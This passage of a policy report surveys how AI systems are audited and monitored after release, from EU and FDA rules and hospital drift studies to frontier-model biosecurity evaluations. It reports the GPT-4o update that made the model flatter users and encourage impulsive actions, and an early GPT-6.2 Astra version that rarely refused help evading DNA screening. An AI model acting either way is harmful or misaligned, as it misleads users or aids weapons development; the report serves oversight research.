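The provider must then turn these requirements into measurements, a step that ETSI calls *operationalisation*. It identifies relevant qualities, such as accuracy or privacy, and the risks to each. For every risk, it defines a requirement, a metric with a unit, a threshold if there is one, and the method and frequency of measurement. It must justify each threshold by the system's intended use and risk class, and identify sources of uncertainty, including any randomness in the system or the testing tools. But if the provider accepts a risk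 instead of reducing it, the assessment does not cover that risk, so an auditor who looked only at the monitoring results might never learn of it.

The provider records these decisions in a file that people and software can both read, and the people with an interest in the system review and approve it. Monitoring software then uses the file as its settings. It gathers evidence such as logs, samples of outputs and test results, compares the measurements with the thresholds, and writes a report. A new assessment starts at the planned times and whenever the provider releases a new model. Events such as severe drift or a security problem can also trigger one.

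If the results meet the thresholds, the system receives or keeps its conformity status. Otherwise, the status must be revoked or adjusted, but ETSI gives no general rule for choosing between the two. The provider corrects the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

ETSI illustrates the method with two invented companies. One supplies an assistant that summarises customers' support requests and drafts replies. The assistant might expose names, email addresses or phone numbers. The other company predicts an online retailer's sales, and its model could become inaccurate if shoppers' habits change.

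| | Support assistant | Sales forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of outputs and log entries in which a scan detects personal data | PSI comparing training data with current data |
| Frequency | Weekly and at each release | Daily and at each release |
| Limit | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| Who set the limit | The provider's engineering team | "The team" |
| Result | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| Status | Conformant | Non-conformant (temporary) |
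| Corrective plan | None | Retrain on recent data and update how the software rescales its inputs, by 15 August 2025 |

The support assistant's written requirement prohibits readable personal data in its answers or logs. The engineers considered a limit of zero impractical because the scanning tools sometimes mistake harmless text for personal data, so they documented a detection rate below 0.5% as an acceptable risk. Allowing for these mistakes is reasonable, but the limit does not separate them from real leaks. In a month with 100,000 outputs and log entries, a rate of 0.3% would mean 300 detections, all of which could be real leaks. The scanner may also miss some leaks. If it found only half of them and made no false detections, the true rate would be 0.6%, which is above the limit.

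In the forecasting example, the report describes the index as above the limit for three consecutive days. The provider reported the problem on 7 August and gave itself until 15 August to correct it. ETSI does not say whether the retailer should keep using the forecasts in the meantime. The plan to retrain also depends on the new buying habits lasting. If a competitor's one-week sale had caused the drift, a model trained on that week might make worse predictions once the sale ended.

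Both reports refer to the AI Act, but neither limit comes from it. In the forecasting example, the team chose 0.20, although the rule of thumb ETSI cites sets the threshold for major drift at 0.25. The result of 0.27 exceeds both values, but a team that had chosen 0.30 could have reported the same system as conformant.

An outside auditor may provide a check on such choices. ETSI allows a provider to assess itself, give its results to an independent assessor, or use them to obtain a certificate. In every case the provider defines the scope and leads in turning requirements into measurements. The outside assessor verifies or formally accepts these decisions "where applicable". ETSI also envisages a "living certificate", which software could renew or revoke as results arrive. A certification body could then react much faster than at an annual audit, but if the threshold were lenient, the software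 would keep renewing the certificate.

ETSI says its method is not explicitly required by the AI Act, but expects future harmonised standards to call for continuous assessment. It also says the method works better when standards supply precise metrics and thresholds.

### Monitoring duties under the AI Act

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale. The amended text on the AI Act Service Desk's page *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect, record and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data may come from deployers or other sources, and must allow the provider to judge whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. The monitoring should be proportionate to the technology and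 its risks.

The provider has to write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. Article 72 does not specify the measures, the thresholds or how often the provider must check them. Under the 2024 text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the European Commission had to adopt binding rules with a template for the plan by 2 February 2026. The July 2026 amendment replaced that requirement with one for guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027. This is three months before most of the high-risk rules start to apply to providers of hiring tools. Makers of medical devices may add the required elements to the monitoring they already do under device law, if the protection is equivalent.

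Article 73 covers *serious incidents*. As DLA Piper (2025) summarises the definition, these are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

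The provider must report such an incident to the national authorities as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* sets a general limit of 15 days from when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit drops to 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

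The provider then has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Retraining a faulty model immediately, for example, could destroy evidence that investigators need. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

Drift is reportable as a serious incident only if it leads to one of the listed harms. The Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 includes significant drops in accuracy among the possible incidents or malfunctions, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*. If a hiring tool's accuracy fell equally for all applicants, the employer might hire worse candidates, but the provider would probably have nothing to report. If the tool began to reject qualified women because of their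 sex, that could breach their fundamental rights. DLA Piper notes that industry has criticised many terms in the definition of a serious incident as vague, so providers may disagree about less obvious cases.

The two articles depend on each other. A provider that never examined its hiring tool's decisions might not become aware of the discrimination, so the 15 days might never begin. Article 72 therefore requires the provider to look for problems instead of waiting for complaints.

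Article 73 requires makers of medical devices to report only breaches of fundamental rights. If the hospital tool missed a patient who then died, its maker would have to deal with the death under medical device law. Since the 2026 amendment, some other providers must report to the AI Office, the Commission department that helps enforce the Act, instead of to a national authority. They include companies that build a high-risk system on their own general-purpose model, with exceptions for uses such as law enforcement.

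Providers probably have no practical duties under Articles 72 and 73 yet. The amendment did not postpone the articles themselves, but both concern high-risk systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027 or August 2028.

The exemption for systems already on the market leaves a more lasting gap because it also covers monitoring. A system generally loses the exemption only when its design changes significantly, but drift can make it unreliable without any such change. The provider of an old hiring tool might therefore never have to check whether it still works.

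### Approving changes in advance

When monitoring reveals a problem, the maker of a medical device may hesitate to correct it if every update needs a new approval. In the United States, the FDA has tried to reduce this obstacle with the *predetermined change control plan*. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains that a manufacturer can include future modifications in its original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those modifications later without a new application. The FDA published its final guidance in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

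A predetermined change control plan has three parts, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer lists the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their effects.

The maker of the hospital tool might plan to retrain the model once a year on records from new hospitals, without changing its inputs or purpose. It could promise to test each version on 2,000 patients whose records were not used in training, and to release a version only if it caught at least 80% of the patients who deteriorated and raised false alarms for no more than 10% of the others. The assessment of effects might consider whether a model trained on more records from large city hospitals would work less well in small rural ones, and how the maker would detect this.

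The EU has a similar arrangement for changes the provider planned for in the original assessment. In both systems the provider proposes the tests and limits. The FDA reviews them before the product goes on sale, but the provider of a hiring tool in the EU assesses its own plan.

A change control plan covers only modifications to the product, so the maker still needs monitoring to discover that a ward's patients have changed. The planned remedy may also not be enough. If the retrained hospital tool caught only 78% of deteriorating patients, the maker could not release it under the plan. It would have to improve the model further or ask the FDA to approve a different change. Meanwhile, the hospital would have to decide whether to keep using the old version.

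## What does monitoring catch, and what does it miss?

A hospital that keeps using the old version assumes that it will not get much worse in the meantime. Researchers have measured how quickly AI systems deteriorate, at first in simulations and more recently in working hospitals. There is good evidence that systems change after release, but less evidence that monitoring catches the changes in time. Most of the evidence on monitoring comes from organisations describing their own experience.

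### Unchanged systems that became less reliable

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four standard types of model on 32 datasets about the weather, flight delays, share prices and waits for hospital examinations. They trained each model on a year of data, simulated its release on a random date, and compared its error then with its error later. The model got worse in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, even though the researchers had chosen data without abrupt changes. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year and then began to fail, while a simpler model stayed accurate.

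The 91% comes from simulated deployments of models that predicted quantities such as the next day's temperature. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the figure does not mean nine in ten AI products will deteriorate.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their alert levels. System A did almost the same job as the hypothetical hospital alarm tool.

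| System and what it predicts | AUROC before release, in the first six months, and later | Calibration slope at the same stages |
|---|---|---|
| A: transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: a diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: a bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

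The *calibration slope* shows whether predicted risks are too extreme. A slope of 1 means the predictions are spread correctly, and a lower slope means high predictions are too high and low ones too low. System A's slope eventually fell to 0.71, and its intercept, which reflects an overall tendency to overpredict or underpredict risk, fell to −0.36. If Kopanitsa estimated the two figures together in the usual way, about 65% of patients with a predicted risk of 80% would have deteriorated, as would about 4% of those with a predicted risk of 2%.

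A hospital that watched only AUROC would have noticed little of the decline in calibration in the first six months, because AUROC depends on how a model ranks patients, not on the size of the risks it predicts. An index of patients' ages would probably not have helped either, because the decline was much more closely associated with missing and late input data than with changes in the patient population. Software can count missing blood pressure readings immediately, whereas the correct answers needed to check System C took two to eight weeks to arrive.

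These are associations in one organisation's records, and outsiders cannot check them because the systems are anonymous. Kopanitsa analysed the records afterwards, so the study shows that warning signs existed but not that a busy hospital would have noticed them.

Performance can also decline slowly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a study of 1.83 million hospital discharge records from Maryland in which models that predicted deaths stayed effective for more than a year and then declined gradually. An update, however, can change a system's behaviour immediately. *Beyond overall accuracy* gives the example of software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays. A new version raised the median score from 0.35 to 0.61. If clinics had kept the old alert level, the share of people without the disease whom the software correctly cleared would have dropped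 from 45.8% to 23.1%. Among 1,000 such people, about 769 would have received false alarms, up from 542.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried to please users even when this made its answers less honest or sensible. It validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

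OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, before the release, automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The company gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions and released the model.

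OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a fault lasting a few days could reach many people.

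Monitoring worked here in that OpenAI found and corrected a fault its tests had missed. But OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training and believes they probably made the model more agreeable, so a monitoring system that tracked only those ratings might have recorded the flattery as an improvement. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the withdrawal followed widespread complaints. OpenAI does not explain which of its internal signals revealed the problem, so it is unclear how much its own monitoring added to what users were already saying in public.

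The fault was also unusually easy to see. Anyone who received lavish praise for a terrible business plan could recognise the problem and post a screenshot. But a job applicant wrongly rejected by a hiring tool can't tell from the rejection alone that the tool made a mistake.

### What the Mayo Clinic's monitoring found

Some of the most useful evidence concerns routine faults, such as missing results. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors 17 radiology algorithms that it developed itself and that together run more than 10,000 times a week. Before the team expanded its monitoring in 2024, it often learned that results were missing when the radiologists waiting for them reported it.

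A weekly count of runs later showed that two algorithms had stopped working altogether. In one case, staff had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so the software no longer sent those scans to the algorithm. An accuracy test would not have found this, because nothing was wrong with the model.

Another fault went unexplained for much longer. An algorithm that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed more and more often during 2024, but its running average failure rate stayed below 5%. An average can hide such a trend. An algorithm that fails 2% of the time for ten months and 15% of the time for the next two has an average failure rate of only about 4.2% for the year. Specialists had reported individual failures, but each case looked different. Only the annual review showed that the algorithm could not handle the large, finely sliced images from new scanners. When it failed,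 the specialists did the work by hand, and the median time rose from 19 to 44 minutes.

Cook and colleagues assessed their own programme and had no comparison group, so they cannot show how much harm it prevented. In most of the faults they describe, the software produced no result at all. They still relied on people checking the images to find wrong results.

### What practitioners told NIST

Few organisations have published such detailed accounts, so NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked practitioners about their difficulties. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops held in April and May 2025, whose participants included about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The team also reviewed 87 papers and sorted the workshop comments and extracts from the papers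 into six categories of monitoring.

| Category | What it measures | Example for the hospital alarm tool |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of deteriorating patients it catches |
| Operational | Whether the service runs consistently | How often the blood pressure feed fails |
| Human factors | How people and the system work together | Whether nurses make fewer rounds of their own |
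| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Attempts to tamper with patient data |
| Compliance | Whether it follows laws and rules | Whether the hospital keeps the required logs |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | Whether some groups of patients wait longer for care |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The topic also had the longest list of problems, including that organisations know little about who uses their systems and for what.

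Practitioners lack trusted standards for monitoring, which makes it harder for monitoring to make up for weak testing before release. One participant complained of "a lack of standards to monitor post-deployment monitoring against". Others did not know what to measure, which commercial tools to trust, or what to do when a measurement looked abnormal. Measures that suit one use often do not suit another, so a company can't build one monitoring tool for all its systems. Standards bodies face much the same difficulty with tests.

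The participants raised many other problems. Suppliers release new features faster than customers can check them. Employees use AI services on personal accounts that their employers can't see. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the learned values needed to run it), it can't recall the copies. Developers also have little incentive to report incidents, and customers may not pay extra for monitoring.

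A study of this kind is good for discovering problems. If experienced practitioners do not know of a standard they trust, no standard is helping them, even if a suitable one exists. But Rao and colleagues did not measure how common each problem is. They took notes instead of recording the sessions, kept the speakers anonymous and often illustrated a problem with a single remark. The participants considered monitoring necessary, which isn't surprising because the organisers invited people who already worked on it. Their opinions cannot show whether monitoring prevents harm.

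The findings also describe the situation in mid-2025, before ETSI published its specification for continuous auditing. However, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, reached a similar conclusion. It found that experts widely recommend monitoring but have not fully specified what to measure, what results should trigger action or who is accountable. In one of the reviews it covers, 84% of frameworks for introducing AI into health care dealt with planning, but only 24% dealt with improving a system after release.

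### Private records and misleading answers

Even with better standards, privacy would still limit monitoring. To find out why a system fails, a provider needs detailed records of individual cases, but these are also the most private. Removing names may not make the records anonymous, because the times and details of someone's actions can identify them. If a hospital sends the alarm tool's maker only monthly totals, the maker may see that the detection rate has fallen from 80% to 70% without learning that nearly all the missed patients were on one ward.

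Even with full access, the provider may not have reliable correct answers (*ground truth*) to compare with the system's output. The answers may arrive late, and a successful system can change the outcomes used to judge it. Suppose 50 patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra care. The tool flags 40 of them, and the nurses' quick response prevents 20 of those from deteriorating. The hospital will then record 30 patients who deteriorated, 20 of whom the tool had flagged. The tool's detection rate will appear to be 67% instead of 80%, and the 20 patients it helped will count as false alarms. A provider that investigates whenever the rate falls below 75% would open an investigation even though the true rate is above that threshold.

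Reviewers can correct some of these errors by reading patients' notes, but this takes a lot of time. If a doctor spent ten minutes on each of 200 cases, that would be about 33 hours a month. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as often manual and reactive, relying on informal feedback or occasional audits. Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned the cost of computing and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff, but Rao and colleagues don't estimate what monitoring costs.

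### Who has to act

The provider and the deployer each hold part of the evidence, so neither can monitor a system properly alone. According to Papakonstantinou and colleagues, the United States has no general rule requiring deployers to check that a system still meets the conditions under which it was approved.

Many hospitals nevertheless do some monitoring. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, analysed a survey of American hospitals. Of those that used predictive AI in 2024, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after introducing them, and 58% did so for most or all of their models. At another 18%, the respondent did not know, although the survey was addressed to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology. Only about half of the invited hospitals responded,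 and the survey did not establish how good the monitoring was, so even minimal monitoring could have counted.

About three-quarters of the hospitals named several bodies as accountable for evaluating their AI, and a quarter named four. Chang and colleagues compare this to banking, where operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. That can work well if each group has a defined task. Otherwise, the committee and the department may each assume that the other is watching the alarm tool.

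One participant in the NIST workshops asked who could act if monitoring found a problem. The published cases show why this question matters. OpenAI and the Mayo Clinic both had enough warnings, but OpenAI gave them too little weight, and the Mayo team needed a better way to combine them.

### Why incident databases undercount

When organisations do not monitor their systems or publish what they find, outsiders depend on public databases of AI incidents. The best known are the AI Incident Database, which collects reports from volunteers, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses software to collect news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 the first held 1,460 incidents and the second held 9,218.

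Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a case must pass to enter a database. Suppose the hospital tool misses a patient who then dies. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise that the AI contributed to it instead of blaming the illness, record the failure and report it publicly. The database must pick up the report, and the case must fit its definition of an incident. If half of all cases passed each filter, only one in 64 would reach the database. The true proportions are unknown and surely vary. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American teenager may pass the filters easily, but a credit-scoring model that slowly disadvantages a poor district in a country where few people speak English probably will not.

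Companies do little to fill the gaps in incident databases. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared 1,901 incidents with reports that the companies involved had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. They may not have broken any rules, since they have to disclose only what would matter to investors. But without their reports, the databases rely mainly on journalists. The EU's rules on serious incidents will not change this much, because providers must report to the authorities, not the public.

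Press coverage favours sudden events. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce a reportable event. Coverage also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that public interest in AI can inflate the number of reports, while individual failures may attract less attention as the technology becomes routine. A falling count could therefore mean that systems have become safer or that the press is covering fewer of their failures.

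Counts for particular subjects can also be too high. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 8 entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

They also estimated how often chatbots respond badly in such conversations, using figures OpenAI had published about its users. In the United States, the number of bad responses rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, but the number of relevant conversations rose faster, from about 4 million to 12 million. The share with a bad response fell from roughly 60% to 33%. Total harm may have grown even as the average conversation became safer, which could not be learned from a count of news stories. The estimates are rough because they depend on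 other companies' chatbots and users being similar to OpenAI's. Most bad responses do not lead to an injury, so the millions of conversations and the handful of recorded cases measure different things.

### Comparing monitored and unmonitored systems

No published study appears to have compared similar AI systems with and without monitoring to see whether monitoring reduces harm. Kopanitsa showed that systems' performance declines, and Cook and colleagues showed that a monitoring team finds faults. Neither study shows what would have happened without monitoring, since nurses, radiologists or customers might have noticed the same faults soon afterwards.

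A randomised trial could settle the question for one kind of system. Researchers would recruit hospitals that use the same alarm tool and record the same data at each. Half, chosen at random, would receive regular measurements, fixed thresholds and a named person with the authority to act. The others would continue their usual practice. An independent committee would see the data from both groups and intervene if patients were in danger. The researchers would compare how long each serious fault lasted, how many patients the tool missed because of it, and how many hours staff spent on monitoring and false alerts. Reviewers who did not know which group a hospital belonged to would judge the missed cases.

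The trial would have to be large, because only hospitals where something goes wrong would provide useful data. If one tool in five developed a serious fault within two years, a trial with 50 hospitals in each group would have about ten faults per group to compare. Researchers could get a quicker but narrower answer by introducing known faults, such as missing blood pressure readings, into a copy of the tool that has no effect on patients. They could then measure how long each hospital's staff took to notice and correct the fault.

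## How are the most capable general-purpose models assessed?

The developers of *general-purpose models* like OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 choose most of the tests, decide which results would be dangerous, and publish their own verdicts in system cards. Some also give outside evaluators access before release. Nobody has defined correct behaviour for these models, which can write software, review contracts and help design proteins. By contrast, researchers can introduce a known fault into a hospital alarm tool because everyone agrees on what the tool should do.

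### Why existing procedures fit badly

An assessor of the alarm tool can start by specifying the ward, the patients and the harm from a missed case. This is not possible for a general-purpose model, because it has no single intended purpose. The European Parliament explains that the AI Act regulates these models separately, according to their capabilities.

The models also change faster than auditors usually work. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and an update on two smaller models, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), on 7 October. *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers another model, followed on 26 October, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. An auditor who visited once a year would miss most of these models.

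The most feared harms are rare as well as severe. Suppose a model gives someone seriously dangerous help in one conversation in a million. An assessor who held 10,000 test conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing this, and would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance. But if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, it would happen about 500 times a week.

Developers therefore focus their tests on conversations that are likely to go wrong. This makes failures easier to find but does not show how common they are. OpenAI warns that error rates on its difficult test conversations do not represent ordinary use. Developers cannot directly test for the worst harms, because they cannot let volunteers build a weapon to find out whether a model helps them. Instead, they test parts of the task, or a harmless substitute, and infer the rest.

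### How two developers assess the same risk

Anthropic and OpenAI both assess whether their models could help people make biological or chemical weapons, and each has set a lower and an upper threshold. Anthropic calls them CB-1 and CB-2 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon.

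OpenAI's lower threshold, High, concerns a model that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, according to wording quoted by ConductAtlas. In the April 2025 version of the company's framework, the upper threshold, Critical, covered a model that enabled an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or one that could engineer a biological threat, even a known one, from start to finish without human help. A model that automated laboratory work but had no original ideas might therefore reach Critical without reaching CB-2.

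Anthropic set scores that it would consider notable for CB-1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, both above the threshold of 0.80. On virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, compared with an average of 0.22 for human experts. It did much worse on a test of designing DNA that suppliers' safety screening would miss. It met all the criteria for only one pathogen out of ten, and even the "low concern" level required all ten. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it doubts the scores show whether the designs would work. Anthropic concluded that the model may have reached CB-1 and applies the corresponding safeguards.

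Small differences in these scores mean little. Claude Opus 5 led Claude Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the image questions, but after Anthropic updated the software for those questions, Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55. Anthropic reasonably does not consider these differences meaningful, so a score of 0.81 against a mark of 0.80 deserves the same caution.

The verdict on CB-2 depended much more on judgement. Specialists tried to plan attacks with the model's help and rated its assistance from 0 to 4, where 4 meant insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

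Anthropic and an outside partner, Frontier Design Group, also ran an exercise with a harmless substitute task, in which five teams used the model to help plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. If generalists could match specialists, the model might be making scarce expertise less important. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure.

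Five teams were too few to establish whether specialists still had an advantage. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two specialist teams would still have taken the top two places by chance one time in ten, so even that ranking, the clearest possible, would have been weak evidence of an advantage.

Anthropic concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2 because it had few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and made mistakes that only experts would catch. It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but asked what higher number would have changed the answer.

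OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The model's system card has separate groups of tests for High and Critical, and some newer tests labelled exploratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of three. In the first, the model predicts the outcomes of experiments and is tested on 21 unpublished results from seven academics, which it is unlikely to have seen in training. In the second, it has to invent methods for computational biology. In the third, from Sequitur Research, it carries out as much of a simulated laboratory project as it can, which is relevant to the automation part of the Critical threshold.

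| | Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | CB-1: significant help with known weapons for people with basic technical training | High: meaningful help for a novice to cause severe harm |
| Upper threshold | CB-2: replaces scarce experts in developing new weapons | Critical: helps experts create new threats, or completes the engineering alone (2025 wording) |
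| Verdict | Treated as CB-1, below CB-2 | High |
| Examples of tests | Expert red-teaming, a team exercise, virology tasks, RNA design | Predicting unpublished experiments, inventing methods, simulated laboratory work |
| Outside checks | Outside experts and partners contributed, but Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself | SecureBio tested several versions before release and published a summary |

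These verdicts do not show which model would be more useful to an attacker. Even tests with the same name may not be comparable. Both Anthropic's card and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, include tests of predictions about AAV capsids, the viral shells that some gene therapies use. But the companies may have used different data or instructions. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores even between its own system cards, because its tests and grading methods change.

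The thresholds can also change. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold as it learns more, but readers then need to check whether a new verdict reflects a different model or threshold.

### What outside evaluators have found

External testing can lead a developer to change a model before release. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on versions with different safeguards. An early version without its *system-level classifiers*, the separate software that blocks dangerous exchanges, rarely refused requests for help evading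 DNA screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

The public would probably not have received the dangerous answers, since every version with full production safeguards refused the requests every time. But the evaluators found a weakness that the other safeguards had hidden, which was possible only because OpenAI let them switch those safeguards off.

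Outsiders may also disagree with a company's conclusion. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 below its threshold for automated research partly because AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. According to Mowshowitz, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three times. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic again decided that its new model had not crossed the threshold. METR's estimate and Anthropic's threshold may measure different things, because researchers can work twice as fast without making twice as much progress, but the estimate is close enough to a doubling that the definition of progress matters a great deal.

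On biology, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* urges Anthropic to have third parties develop new CB-2 tests and conduct independent risk assessments. An independent assessment would add a second judgment of the risk, which the company makes alone if third parties only run tests.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's main guide for providers of general-purpose models is the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all these providers, while its safety and security chapter is only for those with the most advanced models, which the AI Act treats as posing a *systemic risk*.

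A company can use the Code to demonstrate compliance with the Act but gains no presumption of conformity, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The Act reserves that advantage for harmonised standards, and the Code did not go through the process for making one. By October 2026, the Commission had not requested any standard for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission instead referred companies to the Code, calling it a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards. The two are comparable as practical guidance, but a company that follows the Code may still have to persuade the authorities that it complies with the Act.

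Like EN 18286, the Code deals at length with how a company should organise its work. Its Commitment 8 requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets these duties and includes a detailed checklist. An official could use the checklist to find out who at Anthropic is responsible for biological risk, but not to decide whether Mythos 5.1 has reached CB-2.

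### American guidance and bills

In the United States, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has drafted NIST AI 800-2, a set of practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 and says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the practices are voluntary. A companion document on statistics, NIST AI 800-3, uses results from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to show how a more elaborate statistical model can often measure the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current methods.

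This guidance could make an automated virology test more reliable, but the verdict on CB-2 relied heavily on other evidence. A July 2026 good-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes red-teaming, tests of AI agents that carry out long tasks, and the interpretation of results.

Congress is considering stronger measures, but none had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy publication Transformer, described three major proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models.

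- **The FRONTIER Act:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports. Trahan's later revision sets no binding federal safety standards.
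- **The MONITOR Act:** Senator Adam Schiff's bill would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act:** This discussion draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to others. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

The bills have also changed from earlier versions. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for these models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. Transformer reports that none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws.

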